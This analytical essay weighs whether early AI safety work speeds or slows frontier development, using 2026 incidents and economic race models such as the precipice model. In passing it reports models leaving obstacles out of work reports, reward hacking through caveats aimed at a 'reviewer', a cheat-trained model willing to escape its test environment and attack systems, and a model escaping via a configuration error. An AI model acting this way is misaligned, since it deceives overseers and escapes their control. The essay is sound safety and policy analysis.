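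GPT-6.2, the replacement, was not clearly safer than GPT-6, the model customers already had. thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's test report, in which GPT-6.2 did about as well as GPT-6 on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. One of OpenAI's complaints about GPT-6.1 had been how it reported its work to users. The report compares GPT-6.2 with GPT-6, so GPT-6.2 may still be a large improvement on GPT-6.1.

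### Faults that early checks caught, and faults they missed

Anthropic's work on reward hacking, in which a model finds ways to score well without doing the task, is the closest parallel to Toyota's front-loading. The company did not detect reward hacking in an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, until late in training. It then built monitoring tools, and in February 2026 staff noticed a new model addressing comments to a "reviewer" nobody had mentioned and adding excessive caveats to earn a reward meant for honesty. They returned to a copy of the model from before it learned these behaviours.

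When engineers find a fault in a training run and have to return to the last good copy, they lose the days of training since the fault began, plus the time for the repair. In this case they noticed the fault after three days. If nobody had checked until the end of a 30-day run, a fault that began on the first day would have wasted 30 days of training, ten times as much. Early detection therefore reduced rework.

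By the spring, though, Anthropic was producing training environments faster than its reviewers could vet them. The software company with the doubled output target had a similar problem with code. During the April freeze, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for faults such as rewards a model could cheat and tasks that did not work, and it reinstated them only after they were repaired.

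Anthropic also tested what happens without such checks by training a large Claude model on 80 environments in which it could cheat. In simulations, the trained model was willing to break out of its test environment and attack other systems. The same model before this training, and several released Claude models, did not misbehave to the same degree. This is good evidence that faulty environments can cause dangerous behaviour. However, the test was an extreme case because all 80 environments were faulty, and it did not measure development time. Anthropic suspects that its quality control prevented worse incidents and that the remaining gaps contributed to the incidents that did occur.

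OpenAI's record more directly suggests avoidable delay. In its technical report on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. After that incident, the company cut many of the connections between its research systems and the internet but kept some for purposes such as logging. It had to stop again in September. Large teams of AI agents searched the remaining connections for weaknesses only after that second stop, and Business Standard reports that they found some in almost every one. A search on that scale in August might have made the September pause unnecessary. But the September model got out through a configuration error, which the agents might not have found a month earlier.

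### Would starting earlier have been quicker?

To say that earlier safety work would have saved time, one needs to know how much time it would have taken. Neither company has published that. Let e be the delay that the extra work would have caused, D the length of the pauses it was meant to prevent, p the chance of those pauses without the work, and q the chance with it. The work saves time on average only if

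e < (p − q)·D

OpenAI's two pauses with published lengths add up to 25 days. Suppose that in the spring the chance of losing those days was 60%, and that more safety work would have cut it to 20%. The work would then have saved time on average only if it delayed the project by less than 10 days. Hindsight can make these chances look like 100% and zero, which would raise the limit to 25 days.

The value of e depends on whether the work can run alongside training, so Clark's point about the critical path applies. The next run may start on time if a separate team secures the research systems while the researchers are still designing the run, but it starts late if the same engineers have to do both. In a company-wide effort that began in April, Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, rotated some researchers out of model training, and stopped most new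 product features. By early summer, most teams had met the conditions for returning. If the engineers stayed for two months on average, they spent about 25 person-years on this work. The effort also delayed new features for users.

This effort also complicates the comparison between the companies. Anthropic started months before the July incidents, yet it still had incidents and paused some training for several weeks. It had paid too little attention to evaluations, especially those in other companies' environments. Early work takes time and doesn't prevent incidents in parts of the system it doesn't cover, but without it Anthropic might have had to pause much more training.

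Some of the delays were for precautions rather than repairs. OpenAI slowed down in August partly because Astra might have reached the highest level of hacking skill in the company's safety framework, and it later concluded that it had. Astra was not involved in the Hugging Face break-in, and the company would have needed stronger protections for such a model even if nothing had gone wrong in July. Building them earlier would have shortened the wait only if OpenAI had anticipated Astra's abilities.

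A pause in training does not necessarily delay a product. Astra went on sale in September, days after OpenAI lifted the hold on its largest training run, which was for future versions. GPT-6.2 may always have been due in November, in which case OpenAI lost some weeks of GPT-6.1 sales but did not delay GPT-6.2. Other developers' schedules also matter. If a company with weaker safeguards did not pause during the same months, perhaps because its models were less capable or because nobody was looking for incidents, its neglect would not have cost it any time.

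Front-loading also assumes that engineers know how to fix the problems they find. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) is based on conversations with more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. They said that researchers had found no technical solution for controlling the most advanced models, and some thought the companies should stop training new ones. If no solution is known, finding the problem a few months earlier gives researchers more time to look for one but doesn't guarantee an earlier release.

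### Delay with no visible saving

Much ordinary safety practice in 2026 slowed development. OpenAI wrote in August that securing its research systems had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), which OpenAI published in November, describes safety reviews between stages of development and says that the company's new requirements slow the pace of releases. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that the company had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to allow for more security.

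Monitoring uses computing, which can be roughly converted into time. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses 20% as much computing as the activity it monitors. If that activity takes up half of a project's computing, and computing limits the project's speed, 100 days of work would take 110. For monitoring to make up those 10 days, it would have to prevent about one pause like September's in every 110 days of work. That rate is conceivable, since OpenAI stopped twice in one summer, but nobody knows how many pauses monitoring prevents. Monitoring also causes pauses, because staff are expected to halt the work if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false.

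Staged access also limits revenue. At first, OpenAI gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's advanced hacking skills, and it warned other users that its safety checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work. The checks may well prevent serious harm, but most of that harm would fall on people outside the company, so preventing it doesn't speed up OpenAI's next model.

Even short delays can matter commercially. Mozilla estimated in September that the best freely downloadable models were just over four months behind the leading American ones, according to Tom's Hardware. Losing 25 days while the developers of those models kept working would use up about a fifth of that lead. Yet OpenAI said GPT-6.2 Astra beat the most powerful model in Anthropic's Fable line on a test of professional work, according to Bloomberg, so the pauses had not obviously left OpenAI behind in that market.

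The companies' statements about delay also warrant some caution. A firm that wants to look responsible has reason to stress how much it gave up. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute Europe told Tom's Hardware that commercial interests play a large part in the companies' arguments about safety, though he thinks many of the concerns are genuine. An admission that safety work slows releases is still more credible than a claim that it does not, because customers and investors would prefer to hear the second. As with Daihatsu's test results, outsiders can check little of this. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot review and had not verified the fixes by late October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

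### Records that would settle it

The companies probably have most of the data needed to measure how safety work affects development speed. For each serious fault, they could publish when it entered the project, when someone noticed it, and how much training or engineering they had to repeat. They would need to separate repeated work from idle time and from protections they would have had to build anyway. Planned and actual dates for each stage would show whether a pause delayed the release or only used up slack in the schedule. Figures for the staff hours and computing used for safety at each stage would supply the missing data on what starting safety work earlier requires.

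Such records would still have the same problem as the car surveys, because a well-run company may be both more careful and faster. A company could avoid this problem by introducing a stricter check to different teams at different times, in random order. Anthropic could have run a similar test in the spring, when it required every repaired training environment to pass a new review before being used again. If it had reviewed a random half of the environments first and used the two halves in separate runs, it could have compared how many days each run lost to faults, how capable the resulting models were, and how long the reviews took.

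## AI race models in which safety can raise speed

The AI companies' records don't show whether earlier safety work would have made them faster. Most race models include an assumption about this, usually that every unit of safety makes a developer slower. If the first units save time instead, the predicted race becomes less dangerous but doesn't end.

### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents the best-known race model. In it, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, its skill at building AI, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first.

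The winner's AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e is the enmity between the teams. A team doesn't mind who wins when e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. If µ is large, skill mostly decides the race, and if µ is small, a team can easily overtake a more skilful rival by cutting precautions. Suppose there are n teams and none knows any team's capability, including its own. In equilibrium, where no team can gain by changing its choice alone, each chooses

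s = µ/(e·n)

or total safety if the formula gives more than 1. With two teams, full enmity and µ = 0.2, safety is 0.10 and the chance of disaster is 90%. Halving the enmity doubles safety to 0.20, while having five teams instead of two lowers it to 0.04.

The race becomes more dangerous when teams know more about capabilities. If each team learns its own capability, or if all capabilities become public, the chance of disaster in the two-team example is about 93% under Armstrong and colleagues' formulas. A team that knows it is weak takes more risks to compensate, and a leader that knows its rival is close behind can't take many precautions without losing its lead.

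With full enmity, a team's expected payoff is its chance of winning multiplied by s. Speed and safety are therefore already complements in the strict sense, because a better chance of winning is worth more to a team whose AI is likely to work. The teams still end up with very little safety because, under the performance function that turns capability and safety into speed, they can gain speed only by giving up safety. The firm in Cohen and colleagues' model faced the same kind of tradeoff between an earlier launch and better product performance.

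Armstrong and colleagues suggest directing research towards kinds of AI where cutting precautions brings little advantage. They treat the size of that advantage as depending mostly on the technology. The factory and software cases suggest that it also depends on how well an organisation works.

### How other models make safety costly

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) gives each developer a simpler choice between being safe and unsafe. Safety precautions reduce a safe developer's payoff in every round of the race, and it moves at speed 1. An unsafe developer avoids that reduction and moves at a higher speed v, but with probability p it suffers a setback and loses everything it has gained. Developers tend to copy strategies that have done well.

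When the race is short and the prize is large, developers as a group do better with safety if p is above 1 − 1/v, but safe behaviour spreads only if p is above 1 − 1/(3v). If unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast as safe ones, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. Han and colleagues call the range between them the dilemma zone, where developers cut corners although they would all do better if nobody did. Below 33%, cutting corners is best even for the group, so regulation would do harm.

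The dilemma zone disappears if safe developers are faster. A safe developer who meets an unsafe one then wins the whole prize, and two safe developers share it without any risk of a setback. The only remaining advantage of cutting corners is a small saving in cost. But this result depends on developers having only two options, safe or unsafe. If they can choose any level of safety, they can still race over how much to choose.

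Experiments with similar games have kept the assumption that safety slows development. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that people who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. In the game that *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) uses to study language models, a safe move advances a company by 1 step and an unsafe move by 1.5. The unsafe move also has a higher payoff in each round (2.4 against 1.0 if the rival is safe, and 2.0 against 0.6 if it isn't), so the only reason to avoid it is the risk of a setback. These experiments can show how players respond to a trade-off between safety and speed, but they can't show whether AI developers face one.

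*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), models two states racing for a military technology. Each state learns more over time and can wait, deploy the most capable version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The more capable version is more likely to win and more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states. The paper acknowledges that the design that gives a weapon the greatest advantage can sometimes reduce some of the shared risks. It claims only that serious trade-offs are common enough to be worth studying, a more modest claim than the model's equations might suggest.

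### Models that allow a negative tax

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, come closer to letting safety and performance support each other. Their developers buy computing power and divide it between the two. Let Xₛ be the amount for safety and Xₚ the amount for performance. Then

Performance = B·Xₚ^β

Safety = A·Xₛ^α·Performance^(−θ)

A developer's chance of winning is its share of total performance. The number θ sets the safety tax. A more capable system is harder to make safe if θ is positive and easier if θ is negative. Jensen and colleagues think θ might be negative when customers want only products that are both capable and safe, as with self-driving cars.

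Even then, spending on safety never makes a developer faster. If α and β are both 0.5 and θ is −1, safety is proportional to √(Xₛ·Xₚ). For a fixed amount of computing, safety is then highest when the developer splits the computing evenly between safety and performance, and spending more than half on safety would reduce both. A negative θ can therefore set a maximum for sensible safety spending, whereas early checks that save rework would set a minimum.

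The sign of θ still affects policy. When disaster can come from any developer and θ is low, Jensen and colleagues find that subsidising the weaker of two developers is safer than subsidising the stronger. Developers with little or no trade-off stay careful even in a close race, and subsidising the stronger one would push the weaker one to cut corners. When θ is high enough, subsidising the stronger developer is safer, because its lead gives it room to be careful. Jensen and colleagues checked these claims by computing many examples rather than proving them.

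Models from 2026 mostly return to a trade-off between speed and safety. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms divide scarce resources between the two, and safety lowers the risk of doom but delays AGI. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), a laboratory divides its computing among customers, capability research and safety research. It could take computing for safety from customers instead of capability research, which would reduce revenue but not speed. However, Gan keeps safety effort fixed and studies only how much computing goes to capability research.

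*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) makes the conditional claim that if alignment slows capability growth, competing countries reduce it to the minimum they can get away with. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) instead states as fact that developing AI without regard for safety is faster and easier. That may well be true if complete safety is compared with none, but it doesn't follow that the first precautions slow a developer down.

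Years ago, in the LessWrong discussion *AI arms race*, a commenter on the precipice model suggested that teams might need to be safe in some respects for their AI to be effective in the real world.

### A constructed variant of the precipice model

A small change to Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model illustrates what would follow if safety could raise speed. The variant is hypothetical, and its numbers are not estimates.

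Two teams have full enmity and don't know their capabilities, which lie between 0 and 0.2. A team with capability c and safety level s scores c + g(s) instead of the original model's c − s, where g(s) is the effect of safety on speed. Total safety always slows a team as much as in the original model, so g(1) = −1, but g(s) can differ from −s at intermediate levels of safety.

Suppose both teams choose the same s, and one of them considers raising it by a tiny amount ε. Each team wins half the time, so the extra safety adds ε/2 to the team's chance of winning with an AI that works. It also changes the team's score by ε·g′(s), where g′(s) is the slope of g. With capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 0.2, this changes the chance of winning by ε·g′(s)/0.2, and each win is worth s. In equilibrium the two effects cancel out:

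1/2 + s·g′(s)/0.2 = 0

The table compares three versions of g. In the first, which is the original model, every unit of safety lowers the score by the same amount. In the second, −s², the first units barely lower the score and later ones lower it more. In the third, s − 2s², adding safety raises the score until s reaches 0.25 and lowers it after that.

| Effect of safety on score, g(s) | Fastest level of safety | Equilibrium safety | Chance of disaster | Change in score compared with no safety |
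|---|---|---|---|---|
| −s | 0 | 0.10 | 90% | −0.10 |
| −s² | 0 | 0.22 | 78% | −0.05 |
| s − 2s² | 0.25 | 0.33 | 67% | +0.11 |

The third version resembles the constructed project in which about 9 weeks of early checking gave the shortest lead time. A team below the peak at 0.25 is below its performance frontier, and a team above the peak is on that frontier.

With −s², safety rises from 0.10 to 0.22 without any gain in speed. That is more than half of the full improvement to 0.33, so keeping the delay from the first precautions small would help considerably even if they never saved time.

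### A floor under safety and a race above it

Under full enmity, no team gains by choosing less safety than the level at which it is fastest. Its payoff is its chance of winning multiplied by the chance that its AI works, and going below that level reduces both. This holds whatever the rival does and whatever the teams know about each other's capabilities. Adding a little safety at that level barely reduces speed, so when capabilities are unknown, both teams choose somewhat more safety than that.

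Lower enmity complicates this, because a team then also benefits when its rival succeeds. Losing to a rival with safety r is worth (1 − e)·r, and the argument above works only if winning at the peak is worth at least that much. If enmity is 0.3, for example, equilibrium safety is 0.44. A team at the peak would value its own victory at 0.25 and its rival's at 0.7 × 0.44, or about 0.31, so it would rather lose. In such cases a team could conceivably prefer to drop below the peak to slow itself down.

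But it would do even better by matching its rival's safety, because winning would then be worth more to it than losing. So as long as there is some enmity, the best choice is never below the peak.

The floor matters most when teams have the strongest incentive to skimp on safety. The next table keeps two teams and full enmity but varies µ, the highest possible capability.

| µ | Safety with −s | Safety with −s² | Safety with s − 2s² |
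|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.58 |

When skill hardly matters, safety falls almost to zero in the original model but stays just above 0.25 in the third version. When skill matters a great deal, the original model produces more safety than the third version. Full safety slows a team by the same amount in all three versions, so if the first safety measures slow it only slightly or save time, the last ones must slow it more. Teams that would otherwise have adopted most of the measures therefore stop sooner. Complementarity between safety practice and speed raises safety in fierce races but could lower it in relaxed ones.

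The floor also limits how much safety falls when more teams compete. With five teams and µ = 0.2, safety falls from 0.10 to 0.04 in the original model, but only from 0.33 to 0.29 in the third version.

Both teams in the variant would do better if they both chose total safety. Each would then win half the time with an AI that certainly worked, for an expected payoff of 0.5, compared with about 0.16 in the equilibrium of the third version. However, a team that moved towards total safety alone would lose too many races to benefit. When safety saves time, the race to the bottom therefore stops at a different point, but the teams still need an agreement or a rule to get much closer to total safety.

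At such an equilibrium, developers would correctly report that more safety would slow them down. In the third version, at a safety level of 0.33, extra safety lowers the score by about 0.3 units per unit added. OpenAI's statements about costly delays in 2026 are therefore consistent with a plain trade-off, but also with a model in which safety raises speed up to a point that the company has already passed. Distinguishing between the two would require knowing what happened to developers that took fewer precautions.

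### Finding the peak

The calculation assumes that developers know how safety affects their speed. If both teams in the third version wrongly believe that every unit of safety slows them down by the same amount, they choose a safety level of 0.10, as in the original model. The chance of disaster is then 90%, even though more safety would make both teams faster.

Competition could correct the error. If one team learns the truth while the other stays at 0.10, its best choice is about 0.35, and it then wins 62% of the time. But the opposite error is worse for the team that makes it. If any amount of safety reduces speed, a team that chooses 0.33 against a rival at 0.10 always loses, because the gap in their scores is larger than any possible difference in capability. A developer with no good evidence about where speed peaks has some reason to be wary of claims that more safety will increase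 its speed.

Car makers could learn from decades of each other's projects, but in the precipice model there is only one race, and a disaster ends it. Real AI developers train many models before reaching anything so decisive, so they can learn from smaller faults if these resemble the serious ones. Developers who know that a practice saves time may still skip it, as managers at NASA and Daihatsu cut tests whose purpose their organisations understood.

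### Arriving sooner at something dangerous

A practice that saves time also brings powerful AI closer. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that rapid development threatens careful development and society's ability to adapt. The precipice model can't represent this problem because it includes which team finishes first but not when. In the third version, both teams also score higher than they would with no safety, so if the score represents speed, the winner finishes earlier.

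Gan's model gives a sense of how large the effect could be. It covers the period between AI automating machine-learning engineering and AI surpassing human scientists in every field. In the main example, with three competing laboratories, this period lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. If the laboratories followed a common rule on how much computing goes to capability research, the period would last 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would fall to about 4%. Forcing each laboratory to devote 25% of its computing to safety while the race continues would lower the chance only to about 54%. Gan takes the most important inputs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, so these figures illustrate an argument and don't estimate the real risk.

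The chance of catastrophe in this model is 1 − exp(−H), where H is the danger accumulated along the way. H is about 1.39 at racing speed, and arriving one month earlier adds about 0.083 to it, which would raise the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 77%. A safety practice that saves a month would have to reduce the danger at every stage by about 6% to leave the overall risk unchanged. A practice that prevents serious misbehaviour might easily do that, but one that mainly avoids wasted training runs might not.

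Even in this model, faster development isn't always more dangerous. Part of the danger comes from training new systems with unknown properties, and part comes from using existing ones. If all of it came from use, at a constant rate, slower development would only add to the exposure. But Gan attributes half the danger to new systems and assumes that safety knowledge accumulates over time, so delay reduces the danger in the main example.

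Safety improvements can also lead developers to take more risks, which *Safety Not Guaranteed* calls risk compensation. In one example with low enmity, where one state is ahead of the other, Stafford and colleagues vary the chance that deploying the most capable version of the technology causes a disaster. Both states wait when that chance is above about 20% and deploy when it is below about 17%. An improvement that lowers the chance from 21% to 16% would therefore lead both states to deploy and increase the overall risk. Larger improvements eventually reduce the overall risk again.

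These arguments weaken the case that faster development benefits society. They don't remove the floor, which depends only on what developers gain for themselves. A developer could also spend the saved time on further testing before release, but it has little reason to in a race. A common rule on pace could make every developer do so, and practices that prevent wasted work would then make the rule easier to follow.

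### Harm that falls on outsiders

Some safety practices, like OpenAI's checks on Astra's users, mainly protect outsiders and save the developer little or no time. The precipice model does not distinguish these practices from those that prevent rework. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that every firm's payoff in a disaster is zero, which implies that a disaster affects all firms equally. Developers in the model therefore always suffer from the disasters they cause. If a winner whose AI causes a disaster instead keeps half its prize, because outsiders bear much of the harm, safety falls from 0.10 to zero in the original model but only from 0.33 to 0.27 in the third version. In the third version, even a winner that kept the whole prize would choose 0.25, because development is fastest at that level of safety.

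When safety work speeds up development, even a completely selfish developer has reason to do some of it. This minimum level of safety is therefore more dependable than one based on fear of disaster, but it covers only the practices that save the developer's own time. A model that represents safety as a single number combines vetting training environments, which can prevent lost training, with screening customers' requests for help with hacking, which mostly protects other people. A better model would give each practice its own effect on speed. In that model, competition would support vetting up to the point where more of it stops raising speed, but would weaken screening, so a developer could look responsible overall while neglecting the practices that matter most to everyone else.

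Liability could move some of these practices into the first group by giving developers a financial reason to avoid harming outsiders. But it would affect speed only if an incident also stopped work, for example by triggering an official investigation.

### When the plain trade-off is the better assumption

Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* treats the assumption of a trade-off between safety and usefulness as very useful for analysing some situations and poor for others. The same is true of assuming a trade-off between safety and speed. That assumption fits a developer that has already adopted the safety practices that save time, because any further ones will slow it down. Frontier theory suggests that such developers may be common among the leaders.

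The assumption that safety slows development also fits safety work that uses the same scarce chips or engineers as capability research and prevents little rework, and races that end before the work saves any time. A check that takes two weeks now and saves six weeks next year does not help a team that expects the race to end in a month.

The choice between releasing a finished model and testing it for another month is usually of this kind too. The extra month delays the release and comes too late to avoid most of the work that earlier checks could have saved. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe study essentially this decision, so their trade-off is a reasonable assumption. It is much less reasonable for the preceding months of training, when a fault can still spoil everything built on it.
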